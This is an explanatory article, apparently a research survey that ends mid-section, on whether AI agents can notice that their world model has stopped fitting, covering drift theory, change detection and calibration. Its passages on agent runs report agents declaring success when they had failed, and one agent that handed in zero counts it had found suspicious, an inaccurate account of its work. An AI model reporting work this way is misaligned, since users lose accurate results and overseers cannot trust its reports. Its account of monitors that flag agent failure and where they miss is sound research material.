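# Can AI agents reliably notice that their own world model has stopped fitting reality?

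## What it means for a world model to stop fitting, and how noticing is measured

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using the observed results of its actions to choose the next one. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, which writes commands for a computer and receives the output. Suppose such an agent has to process some data and plans to save the results in a directory called /workspace. The plan depends on the directory accepting new files, as such directories normally do, although the agent's instructions don't say that it will. But the directory has become read-only, so the save fails. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, study failures of this kind in agents that work at a computer terminal. The task stays the same and still has a solution, but an unstated assumption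 behind an approach that used to work no longer holds.

The read-only directory produces an error message, but a silent fault does not. A silent fault is a result that is wrong, stale or incomplete but in the expected format. For example, a search tool may return last month's records in this month's format, or return half a list that looks complete. An agent that carries on builds on bad data, and its user may find out only after the work is finished, if at all.

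### Two kinds of world model

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict its surroundings. Researchers apply the term to many different things, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions.

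In some agents, the world model is a separate trained predictor. A robot's control software, for example, can give the predictor the current state and a candidate action, get back a predicted next state, and repeat this to compare whole courses of action before moving. Zhu writes the environment's side of this as s(t+1) ~ p( · | s(t), a(t), e), meaning that the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the current state s, the action a and the particular environment e. The predictor approximates p. In Zhu's framework, e stays fixed for the length of a task. If the environment changes during the task and the predictor still approximates the old one, there is a misfit, because its predictions no longer match how the environment behaves. A misfit is easy to look for when the predictor is separate, because one can subtract the predicted outcome from the observed one.

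A language-model agent usually has no such component. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls models of this type implicit because their knowledge is held in learned representations and no internal simulator predicts future states. Zhu explains that the training text is full of descriptions of events, actions and consequences, so learning to predict the next word also teaches the model something about what follows from what. The agent in the example has no entry stating that /workspace is writable, so the assumption shows only in what the agent does.

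*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to think that agents have world models. It proves that any agent that performs close enough to the optimum on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's choices. The proof covers environments whose full state the agent can see, which excludes terminals and websites. It also leaves open whether the agent can inspect its own model. If it can't, it may hold a false assumption and have no way to check it.

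### How the fit fails

Distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives differ from the data it was trained or calibrated on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms. In covariate shift, the inputs X change but the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on dogs in front of grass might be shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, and the right answer is still "dog". In the other form, the relation itself changes. A model that predicts electricity demand from the hour and the weather can go wrong once many households have solar panels, because demand is then different at the same hour in the same weather.

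Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that a change in the inputs can be detected from the inputs alone, but detecting a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes typically requires the outcomes. An agent that never learns whether its predictions were right therefore has little chance of detecting the second kind of change.

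Agents also act, so a third thing that can change is the effect of their actions. Singh and colleagues sort the changes they introduce by which of the agent's assumptions breaks: what it will observe (a file has moved), how it can act (a command is missing), what it may do (it can no longer write to a directory), or how the environment responds (a command still runs but has a different effect). The last kind is the most likely to cause silent faults.

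Finally, an agent's stored information can go out of date while everything it currently observes looks ordinary. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that keep long-term memories about a user, in cases where later evidence undercuts an earlier memory. The conflict is often indirect. For example, if a user mentions a new job in another city, the agent's note about the gym near their old flat is probably out of date, even though the user said nothing about the gym.

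All of these changes can happen suddenly or over time. Cerqueira and colleagues call a change abrupt if it replaces the old regime in an instant, gradual if the old and new regimes mix for a while, and incremental if the regime shifts continuously. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) adds recurring change, such as the seasons, where the old regime returns. An agent that has discarded its old assumptions is then wrong again.

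A single odd observation may be a glitch rather than a sign that the world model has stopped fitting. *Spiking Neural Networks and Online Learning* (2019) calls this a blip and notes that it needs no adaptation, because it has no bearing on later data. Trying again is the right response when a server times out once, but it is useless when a directory is read-only. An agent often can't tell from one observation whether it has seen a glitch or a real misfit, and waiting for more observations takes time.

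An agent may also be uncertain because a task is hard, even if its world model still fits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show that methods that rely on a model's uncertainty can easily confuse difficulty with change. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may have low confidence in its label for a blurred cat, even though its training data included blurred cats, and high confidence that an airplane is a dog. Uncertainty about which answer is right differs from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the same distribution as the training data. Low confidence is therefore weak evidence that an agent has noticed a change. Poor performance is not much better evidence. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* describes the link between drift and a model's losses as "rather vague" and dependent on the type of model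 and the setup.

### Recognition, diagnosis, revision

Noticing has three stages: recognition that something is off, diagnosis of which assumption failed, and revision of the plan. In the directory example, when the words "permission denied" appear on the screen, the agent has only received evidence. It recognises the misfit when it treats the message as contrary to what it expected, and diagnoses it when it establishes that /workspace is read-only. It revises its plan when it restores write access or finds another route that still satisfies the task. For Singh and colleagues, repeating the error message does not count as diagnosis, and a new plan counts as revision only if it clears the obstacle.

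Most evaluations of agents record whether the task succeeded. This measures none of the three stages, because an agent can succeed without noticing that its world model has stopped fitting, or notice and still fail.

An agent can notice that something is wrong and still fail to correct it. In one run that Singh and colleagues describe, an agent running on GPT-5.5 had to count error lines in log files whose text encoding had changed, so that ordinary searches found nothing. It noticed that its counts of zero were suspicious, but it repeated the searches, got zeros again, and reported that the logs contained none of the words it had searched for. In another run, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini saw that the files in its archive had the wrong names, ran the same archive command again, and stopped with the names still wrong.

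An agent can also recover from an error without noticing it, or at least without showing that it did. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them unaided, but in 172 of those cases, nearly a quarter, annotators could find no point at which the agent recognised the error. In one example, an agent switches back and forth between two product pages, learning nothing new, and then buys the product that fits the budget. It never remarks on the loop or makes a targeted correction. Agents may have recognised some of these errors without showing it, but an evaluator who counted every recovery as noticing would be including 172 cases with no visible evidence of it. The errors were mostly the agents' own slips, not changes in their surroundings. Even when agents recovered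 from every annotated error in a run, they completed only 60.0% of the tasks.

Diagnosis seems to help. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed 96% of the runs in which it revised its plan after a diagnosis and 68% of those in which it revised without one. For Mistral-Large-3, the figures were 57% and 16%. Part of the gap may exist because the diagnosed cases were easier. Since GPT-5.5 often succeeded without a diagnosis, success doesn't show that an agent diagnosed the problem, so some newer benchmarks label the stages separately.

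### Measuring detection

Suppose researchers secretly change the environment in 100 runs and leave it alone in another 100. The agent raises an alarm in 80 of the changed runs and 10 of the unchanged ones. Its hit rate, the share of changed runs that it flags, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of unchanged runs that it flags, is 10%. Both rates are needed to judge the agent, since one that raises an alarm every time has a perfect hit rate.

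Cerqueira and colleagues instead use "false-alarm rate" to mean the number of false alarms per unit of time. A continuous stream of data has no natural way to count the occasions on which nothing happened, so the rate can't be calculated as a share of them. Figures based on the two definitions are not comparable.

Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen changed or failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three changed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three normal runs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the changed run scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. AUROC measures how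 well the scores rank cases, but the hit rate and false-alarm rate that a user gets also depend on the threshold.

Detection delay is the number of observations or steps between a change and the alarm. If a tool changes at step 12 and the agent flags it at step 15, the delay is three steps. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on what happens during it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example with a delay of 60 samples, which is two months for daily data and one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second. Speeding up detection in that example would have caused a false alarm at sample 112. Faster detection generally means more false alarms, so the theory of change detection fixes a tolerable level of false alarms first and then minimises the delay. That level is measured as an average run length, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines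 as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed.

Detection delay can also be misleading, because researchers can compute it only for changes that the detector caught. A detector that catches a few obvious changes and misses the rest therefore looks fast. Ignoring delay altogether is also a mistake, and Cerqueira and colleagues criticise an earlier score on which a detector could get a perfect result despite an unacceptable delay.

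A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct, for example when 80 of 100 answers given at 80% confidence are correct. If the environment then changes and only 50 of the next 100 answers are correct, but the stated confidence stays at 80%, that confidence does not reflect the change. Even a well-calibrated model can fail to detect change. If it states 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for changed and unchanged cases.

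### Why rare changes make alarms unreliable

In ordinary use, most assumptions hold most of the time, so even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 case in 100 has changed, and a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 cases, it flags 90 of the 100 that changed and 495 of the 9,900 that didn't. Of its 585 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 15%.

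In general, with b for the share of cases that have changed (the base rate), h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is

b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f).

Raising the hit rate in the example to 100% would increase precision to only about 17%. With the original hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct.

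Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson assumed that about 2 log records in 100,000 belonged to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would then need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a system. The same arithmetic applies to current tools. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests programs that look for invented references in scientific papers, and estimates that if 2% of references are invented, only about 16% of the best independent program's flags are correct.

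For agents, it also matters whether false alarms are counted per task or per step. A rate of 5% per task may be tolerable. At 5% per step, an agent would raise a false alarm every 20 steps on average, and if the steps are independent, it would have a 92% chance of raising at least one during a 50-step task in an unchanged environment. Each false alarm may lead the agent to try to repair something that works.

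Anyone who claims that an agent notices misfits reliably has to report its hit rate, false-alarm rate and delay, measured on the same cases and at the same threshold. Otherwise, the agent could score well on one of these by doing worse on another that isn't reported.

### A signal in the system and a report by the agent

Either the agent or an outside monitor can do the noticing, and a monitor can read a signal from the agent that the agent itself never mentions. Some monitors use only the visible record of a run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes one that looks for runs in which the agent declares success but has failed. When it flagged a tenth of all runs, it caught 72% of these false successes, and half of its flags were wrong.

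Other monitors read hidden activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from those numbers. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) instead measures how far an agent's activations lie from their average in runs known to have succeeded, and uses the largest distance in a run as its score. This requires no trained classifier. On customer-service tasks, the score separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.787, even though the failing agents typically gave no error and finished with a fluent reply. The monitor was designed to detect failure, which can have causes other than a world model that no longer fits.

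A self-report is a statement by the model about its own state, confidence or assumptions, such as a remark that a tool no longer behaves as expected. Signals and self-reports are evidence for different claims. A signal in the activations shows that the system contains information about the problem, but not that this information affects what the agent says or does. A self-report shows that the agent can put the problem into words, which a user needs in order to step in, but the words may have little to do with the agent's internal state. A language model can write "something seems wrong here" because such remarks often follow error messages in its training text, or because somebody asked whether anything was wrong. One check is to count how often the same remark appears in unchanged runs. A more direct check is concept injection, which adds a known pattern to the hidden activations and tests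 whether the model reports the disturbance.

Action needs evidence of its own. The agent that found its zero counts suspicious had recognised a problem and still handed in the zeros.

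## Theory: what any detector can and cannot achieve

### Why learning does not reveal a misfit

An agent that learns by Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical account of learning, will not necessarily notice when its world model stops fitting reality. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its surroundings and a probability for each. After every observation, it multiplies each probability by how likely the observation was under that hypothesis, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Because of the rescaling, the new probabilities depend only on how well the hypotheses predict relative to each other, so if all of them predict badly, the one that predicts least badly still gains probability.

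An agent can become almost certain of a hypothesis even when the same data are overwhelming evidence against it. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about a coin, that heads comes up with probability 0.2 or that it comes up with probability 0.6. The true probability is 0.9. Each head is three times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and each tail is half as likely. If the agent starts undecided and sees nine heads and one tail, it reaches odds of nearly 10,000 to 1 in favour of 0.6. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, it is almost certain of 0.6. But a coin with that probability should give about 60 heads, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so 90 is about six standard deviations too high. Such a coin would give 90 or more heads in roughly 2 out of 100 billion sets of 100 tosses.

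The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth. It is the average, per observation, of the logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under the true distribution to its probability under the hypothesis. In the example it is 0.23 for the hypothesis of 0.6 and 1.15 for 0.2. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions belief narrows to a limited set of hypotheses even when none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for a much larger class of models that belief gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, belief need not settle on one of them. For example, if the coin is fair and the hypotheses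 are 0.3 and 0.7, both are equally wrong, and the agent swings forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

Updating can also be slow when the truth changes from one of the agent's hypotheses to another. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 for 1,000 tosses and then switches to 0.2. The agent has built up so much evidence for 0.6 that it needs about 1,140 more tosses, on average, before it considers the two equally likely.

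A larger set of hypotheses helps, but it can't cover everything. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that however many specifications they think of, there are always others that had not occurred to them. Adding a hypothesis called "none of the above" isn't enough either. The agent would have to calculate how likely the data are under it, which is hard for a hypothesis with no content, and adding it would substantially change all the other probabilities. A language-model agent doesn't explicitly do Bayesian updating, so these results apply to it only by analogy. But they show that an agent could learn flawlessly, by the usual standard, and never discover that its world model is wrong.

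### Checking predictions against the data

Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checking as the remedy. The statistician fits a model, uses it to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one, and checks whether the real data resemble the simulated ones. For the coin, the statistician would simulate runs of 100 tosses with a 0.6 probability of heads and count the heads in each run. A million simulated runs would almost certainly include none with 90 heads, so the model fails the check. The check needs no rival hypothesis, but it is not part of Bayesian updating, so an agent has to run it as a separate step.

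Gelman and Shalizi give an example from their own work on income and voting in the United States. Their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. When they plotted its predictions against survey responses, the two didn't match. They then let the effect vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. This larger model also failed after the 2008 election, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

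A check can miss a fault if it compares the wrong feature of the data. For example, a sequence of 60 heads followed by 40 tails would pass a check on the number of heads but fail one on the longest run of heads. Passing a check is therefore reassuring only if the check would probably have caught the error. Statisticians also dispute whether posterior predictive checks are sensitive enough, partly because these checks test the model on the same data used to fit it.

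With enough data, however, a check rejects any model, because no model is exactly right. If a coin's probability of heads is 0.601 and the model predicts 0.6, the share of heads will typically be six standard deviations from the prediction after about 8.6 million tosses, yet hardly any decision would depend on the difference. The agent has to judge whether a discrepancy matters for its task. A failed check also doesn't identify which assumption to drop. In the voting study, people worked that out by looking at the graphs.

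### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

Many detectors train only on normal data and then have to judge inputs one at a time. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. The detector trains on samples from the distribution of normal data. In use, it receives a mixture in which an unknown share of the inputs comes from some other distribution, and it must label each input as normal or new. The problem is learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training sample grows, for every pair of normal and new distributions under consideration.

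Overlap between the two distributions rules this out. Suppose normal temperature readings are spread evenly between 0 and 10 degrees and new ones between 8 and 18. A reading of 9 could be either. If half of all readings are new, any rule will mislabel at least 10% of all readings. The detector also can't learn the best rule for readings between 8 and 10, because that rule depends on how common new readings are, and the training data don't include that information. Agents have the same problem when a search returns nothing. In the run that Singh and colleagues describe, the agent's counts of zero were the same as they would have been if the log files had contained no errors.

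Fang and colleagues prove that detection often isn't learnable even when the two distributions don't overlap. Their theorem covers families of detectors that have limited flexibility, can flag any given input, and can accept an unlimited number of inputs as normal. Limited flexibility makes learning possible in ordinary classification, where the training data include examples of every class, but it isn't enough here. They prove parallel results for AUROC, so leaving the alarm threshold open doesn't help.

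*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the result by removing every restriction on the detector. Any finite sample of normal data is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between normal and new. A detector that has to be safe against all of them must reject most of the normal inputs it hasn't seen. If a share α of inputs is new, no learning rule can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α). At α = 10%, that limit is 9%, only one percentage point below the error rate of a detector that never raises an alarm.

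In these theorems, a detector must succeed in every case the assumptions allow, and stronger assumptions make detection learnable again. The simplest such assumption is a known gap between normal and new readings. If new readings always lie more than 2 degrees from any normal one, the detector can safely accept everything within 2 degrees of a training reading, and the accepted region grows with the sample. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if designers can state in advance a number of training samples that will be enough for any distribution of normal readings. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always reaches the required accuracy eventually, but the number of samples it needs depends on the unknown distribution.

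| What the designer can assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and new inputs never overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
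| No overlap, the normal region is convex, and normal data have a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum size |

Fang and colleagues find other favourable cases. If the list of possible normal distributions is finite and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can come close to the best result on normal data and on every kind of new data at once. For detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, when normal and new data do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets that condition, but there are so many possible texts that the theorem gives little reassurance in practice.

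Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties, such as a clear gap between normal and anomalous data. A silent fault, such as a stale record in the usual format, instead lies close to normal data or among them, so a detector that looks at one result at a time may be unable to identify it.

### Accumulating evidence over time

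Single observations may be ambiguous, but an agent often gets several after a change. Thirty readings in a row between 8 and 10 degrees are hard to explain if nothing has changed, even though a single reading of 9 is inconclusive. Sequential change detection is the theory of how to combine such evidence.

Its best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. In its basic form, it requires the distribution of observations before the change, f₀, and after it, f₁. For each observation x, the detector calculates ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive if x is more likely after the change and negative if it is more likely before. It keeps a running score c, which starts at 0 and follows the rule that *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) gives as

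c(k) = max(0, c(k−1) + ln(f₁(x(k))/f₀(x(k)))).

The alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold.

If readings have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that shifts from 0 to 1.2 at the change, each reading x adds 1.2x − 0.72 to the score. Starting from 0, a reading of 0.3 would take the score below zero, so it stays at 0. If the next readings are 1.5, 0.2 and 2.0, the score goes to 1.08, 0.60 and 2.28. The average step is −0.72 before the change, so the score keeps falling back to zero, and +0.72 afterwards, so the score climbs. The floor at zero prevents a long normal period from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to offset. Such a deficit slowed the Bayesian agent above.

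A higher threshold lengthens both the delay and the average run length to a false alarm, written γ. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, established the basic limit. For large γ, the shortest possible average delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D,

where D is the KL divergence of the old distribution from the new one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence: each observation after the change supplies D units on average, and the detector needs ln(γ) units before it can stop. Lorden also showed that CUSUM reaches the limit as γ grows, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes as the first optimality result of its kind. Lorden measured delay under the least favourable data before the change. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Lai later proved a matching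 bound for a less pessimistic measure, the average delay given that no alarm has yet occurred.

For a run length of 10,000, ln(γ) is about 9.2. When the mean of normally distributed readings shifts by d standard deviations, D is d²/2. A shift of 1.2 standard deviations gives D = 0.72 and a delay of about 13 observations, while a shift of 0.1 gives D = 0.005 and a delay of about 1,840. Detecting the coin's change from 0.6 to 0.2 takes about 28 tosses, compared with 1,140 for the agent that assumed its coin never changed. All these delays are approximate.

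The formula also shows that making false alarms much rarer adds little delay, while smaller shifts take much longer to detect. Raising the run length a hundredfold, to a million, lengthens the delay for the larger shift only from 13 observations to 19. Halving that shift to 0.6, at the original run length, quadruples the delay to about 51.

An agent can detect a change only before its task ends. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a bound on how many steps detection takes, based on the length of the task, the permitted chance of a false alarm and the permitted chance of detecting the change too late. For a 50-step task with both chances set at 5%, the bound is about 5 steps for a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and 680 for a shift of 0.1. These figures are rough because the bound is exact only for very long tasks, but no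 refinement would reduce the 680 steps to 50.

All this assumes that the distribution of normal observations is known. If it is known only to lie within a range of possibilities, the detector has to distinguish the new distribution from the member of that range that most resembles it. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves a lower bound on delay that depends on this closest match. Suppose that the normal mean could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 and the new mean is 1.2. The nearest normal mean is then 0.7 away, D falls to 0.245, and the delay rises from 13 observations to about 38. An agent with vague expectations therefore takes longer to notice that they have failed, even if its statistical methods are good.

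### Betting that nothing has changed

In most applications nobody knows either distribution. Conformal test martingales, which go back to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003, don't require knowing them. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a betting game. The detector scores how strange each observation is, for example by the size of the prediction error, and ranks that score among all the scores so far on a scale from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new rank at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In that case no strategy can be expected to make money, so if the gambler's money grows a lot, something has probably changed.

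A simple bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.5 plus the rank. A rank of 0.9 turns a starting wealth of 1 into 1.4, and a rank of 0.3 turns it into 0.8. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the world never changes, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however long the detector runs, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. If a change made every rank 0.9, the alarm would come after nine observations.

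The method is slow to detect a change that comes late. Even fair bets typically lose money over many rounds because the losses compound. With the bet above, wealth typically shrinks by about 4% a round, to around 2 × 10⁻²⁰ after 1,000 normal rounds. If every rank were 0.9 from then on, the gambler would need about 143 rounds, instead of nine, to reach 20. The ranking adds a second problem because observations made after the change join the comparison pool and soon make later ones look ordinary.

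Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the standard method's delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change, and in one example it is at least 9% of that time. For the versions that control average run length, the delay can grow with the square root of γ, while the optimal delay grows only with its logarithm. Their fix starts a new gambler at every step, so one always begins just after the change, with no losses to recover. They also let the detector learn from recent ranks how to bet. This method reaches the optimal delay, ln(γ)/D, without knowing either distribution, although the proof concerns changes that come after a long normal period. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, a simpler version with restarts detected the change up to about 350 times faster than the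 standard method.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, apply the same idea to a variant that ranks new scores against a fixed reference sample, which keeps later data out of the comparison. In the existing form of this variant, the median delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation was 24 rounds if the shift came immediately and 216 if it came after 4,000 normal observations. Their new detector splits the initial unit of money among gamblers who start at different times. The total is still one unit, so the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm still holds if the reference sample is representative. After 4,000 normal observations, the new detector caught 90% of the shifts within 72 rounds, while the older method needed 245. The delay still depends partly on when the shift comes, and Liu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable.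 Any detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm has to become more cautious over time, so its delay grows at least logarithmically with the time before the change, even if it knows the distributions before and after the change.

A change that comes very early can be impossible to detect reliably. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if the change follows a fixed number of normal observations and the detector knows nothing about the distribution before or after it, there are always some changes the detector catches no more often than its allowed false alarm rate. A stream with ten normal observations and then thousands of new ones looks almost the same as a stream that was new from the start, and waiting longer doesn't give the detector any more information about what was normal. An agent that enters an unfamiliar system shortly before the system changes is in this position,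 unless it already has reliable expectations from elsewhere.

An alarm from a standard martingale means only that the data have changed, and the change may be harmless. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the inputs change, but the model already predicts well for that group. Their method reweights the ranks to allow for mild changes in the inputs, and runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the second doesn't, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, so using both helps somewhat to diagnose a change as well as detect it.

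### What a summary score throws away

Detectors usually reduce each observation to a score, such as a classifier's confidence or the size of a prediction error. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that this can slow detection. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions of the score is never larger than the divergence between the distributions of the raw data. The two are equal only if the score preserves f₁/f₀, the ratio of the new density to the old, and any loss of divergence lengthens the detection delay.

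In the earlier example, suppose the detector records only whether each reading is above zero. When the mean shifts by 1.2 standard deviations, the share above zero rises from 50% to 88%. Recording only this lowers D from 0.72 to 0.34 and raises the delay at a run length of 10,000 from 13 observations to 27. If the detector records only whether a tool returned an error message, a silent fault leaves the record unchanged. D is then zero, and the detector raises only its usual false alarms, however long it runs.

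*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* makes a similar comparison for language models that begin to produce false text. An ideal observer who could see whether each token, or fragment of text, was hallucinated would detect the onset after about one token. A detector that relies on measurable features of the generation needs longer, because those features carry less information. The choice of score can therefore matter more than the choice of detection algorithm, because the score limits how quickly any algorithm can detect the onset.

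### What changes when the agent acts

Nearly all of these results assume that the detector observes independent data, but an agent's observations are not independent. If an agent reads the same broken file ten times, a detector that assumes independence would count the ten identical outputs as ten pieces of evidence, although the agent learned little after the first. The observations are not exchangeable either. An agent typically explores a directory, then edits files, then runs tests, so its later observations differ from its earlier ones even when everything works. A martingale that tests exchangeability would therefore raise an alarm even when the agent is making normal progress.

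*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of this difficulty by treating a whole episode as one observation. Readings within an episode depend on each other, but separate episodes can be roughly exchangeable. In tests on a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera, the monitors took an average of about 15 iterations to flag a degraded camera and 22 to flag an unfamiliar airport, with no false alarms in 100 trials. Because a method of this kind compares whole episodes, it is poorly suited to finding a change halfway through one.

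The betting argument works for any sequence of observations, independent or not, if the bets are fair given everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. For that, the agent would need a world model that assigns correct probabilities to each observation before it arrives. A separate trained predictor can supply these probabilities, though they may be inaccurate. A language-model agent would have to produce them as an extra step, and errors in them would cause false alarms.

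The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, also determines which evidence it sees, so the divergence D depends on the action. For example, an agent can discover that /workspace is read-only by trying to write to it, but not by reading from it. Suppose one action in 20 touches the changed part of the environment, and each such action supplies 0.72 units of evidence. The average per step is then 0.036, and the detection delay at a run length of 10,000 rises from 13 steps to about 256. An agent that never takes such an action never detects the change, and in at least one experiment limited exploration misled a detector in this way. A detector that ignores the agent's actions may also raise a false alarm when the agent changes its strategy, because the new strategy produces different data even in an unchanged environment.

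An agent can raise D by deliberately testing its assumptions. Writing a small file to /workspace before a long computation takes one step and would immediately reveal that the directory is read-only. But the agent must choose which of its many assumptions to test, and most tests will find nothing wrong.

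## Experiments on stated confidence when the data change

An agent often doesn't find out whether its answers were right. If its stated confidence fell whenever its accuracy fell, a user could treat a drop in its average confidence as a warning without checking any answers.

Suppose a model's accuracy drops from 85% to 60% and its average confidence also drops by 25 points. If its confidence varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a drop of 1.25 standard deviations. By Lorden's formula, a detector with a run length of 10,000 would need about 12 questions to flag it. Now suppose accuracy drops by the same amount, but the model's stated confidence stays at 90% on every question. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points to 30, but it can't be measured without the correct answers.

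Even a well-calibrated model's confidence would not reliably show whether the data have changed. If the model does equally well on a new subject, its confidence stays the same even though the data are different. A fall in confidence may mean only that the questions have become harder.

### Scoring stated confidence

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the n answers:

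ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

In the example, all the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). At 90% confidence, a right answer has a squared difference of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the Brier score in the example rises from 0.13 to 0.33. Lower is better on both measures.

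A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't mean that a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training models to state their confidence. One method produced an ECE of 0.023 on maths problems, but the stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.508).

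### Language models on unfamiliar questions

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that image and text classifiers lose calibration as the test data move further from the training data. Tests on language models in 2026 show the same pattern.

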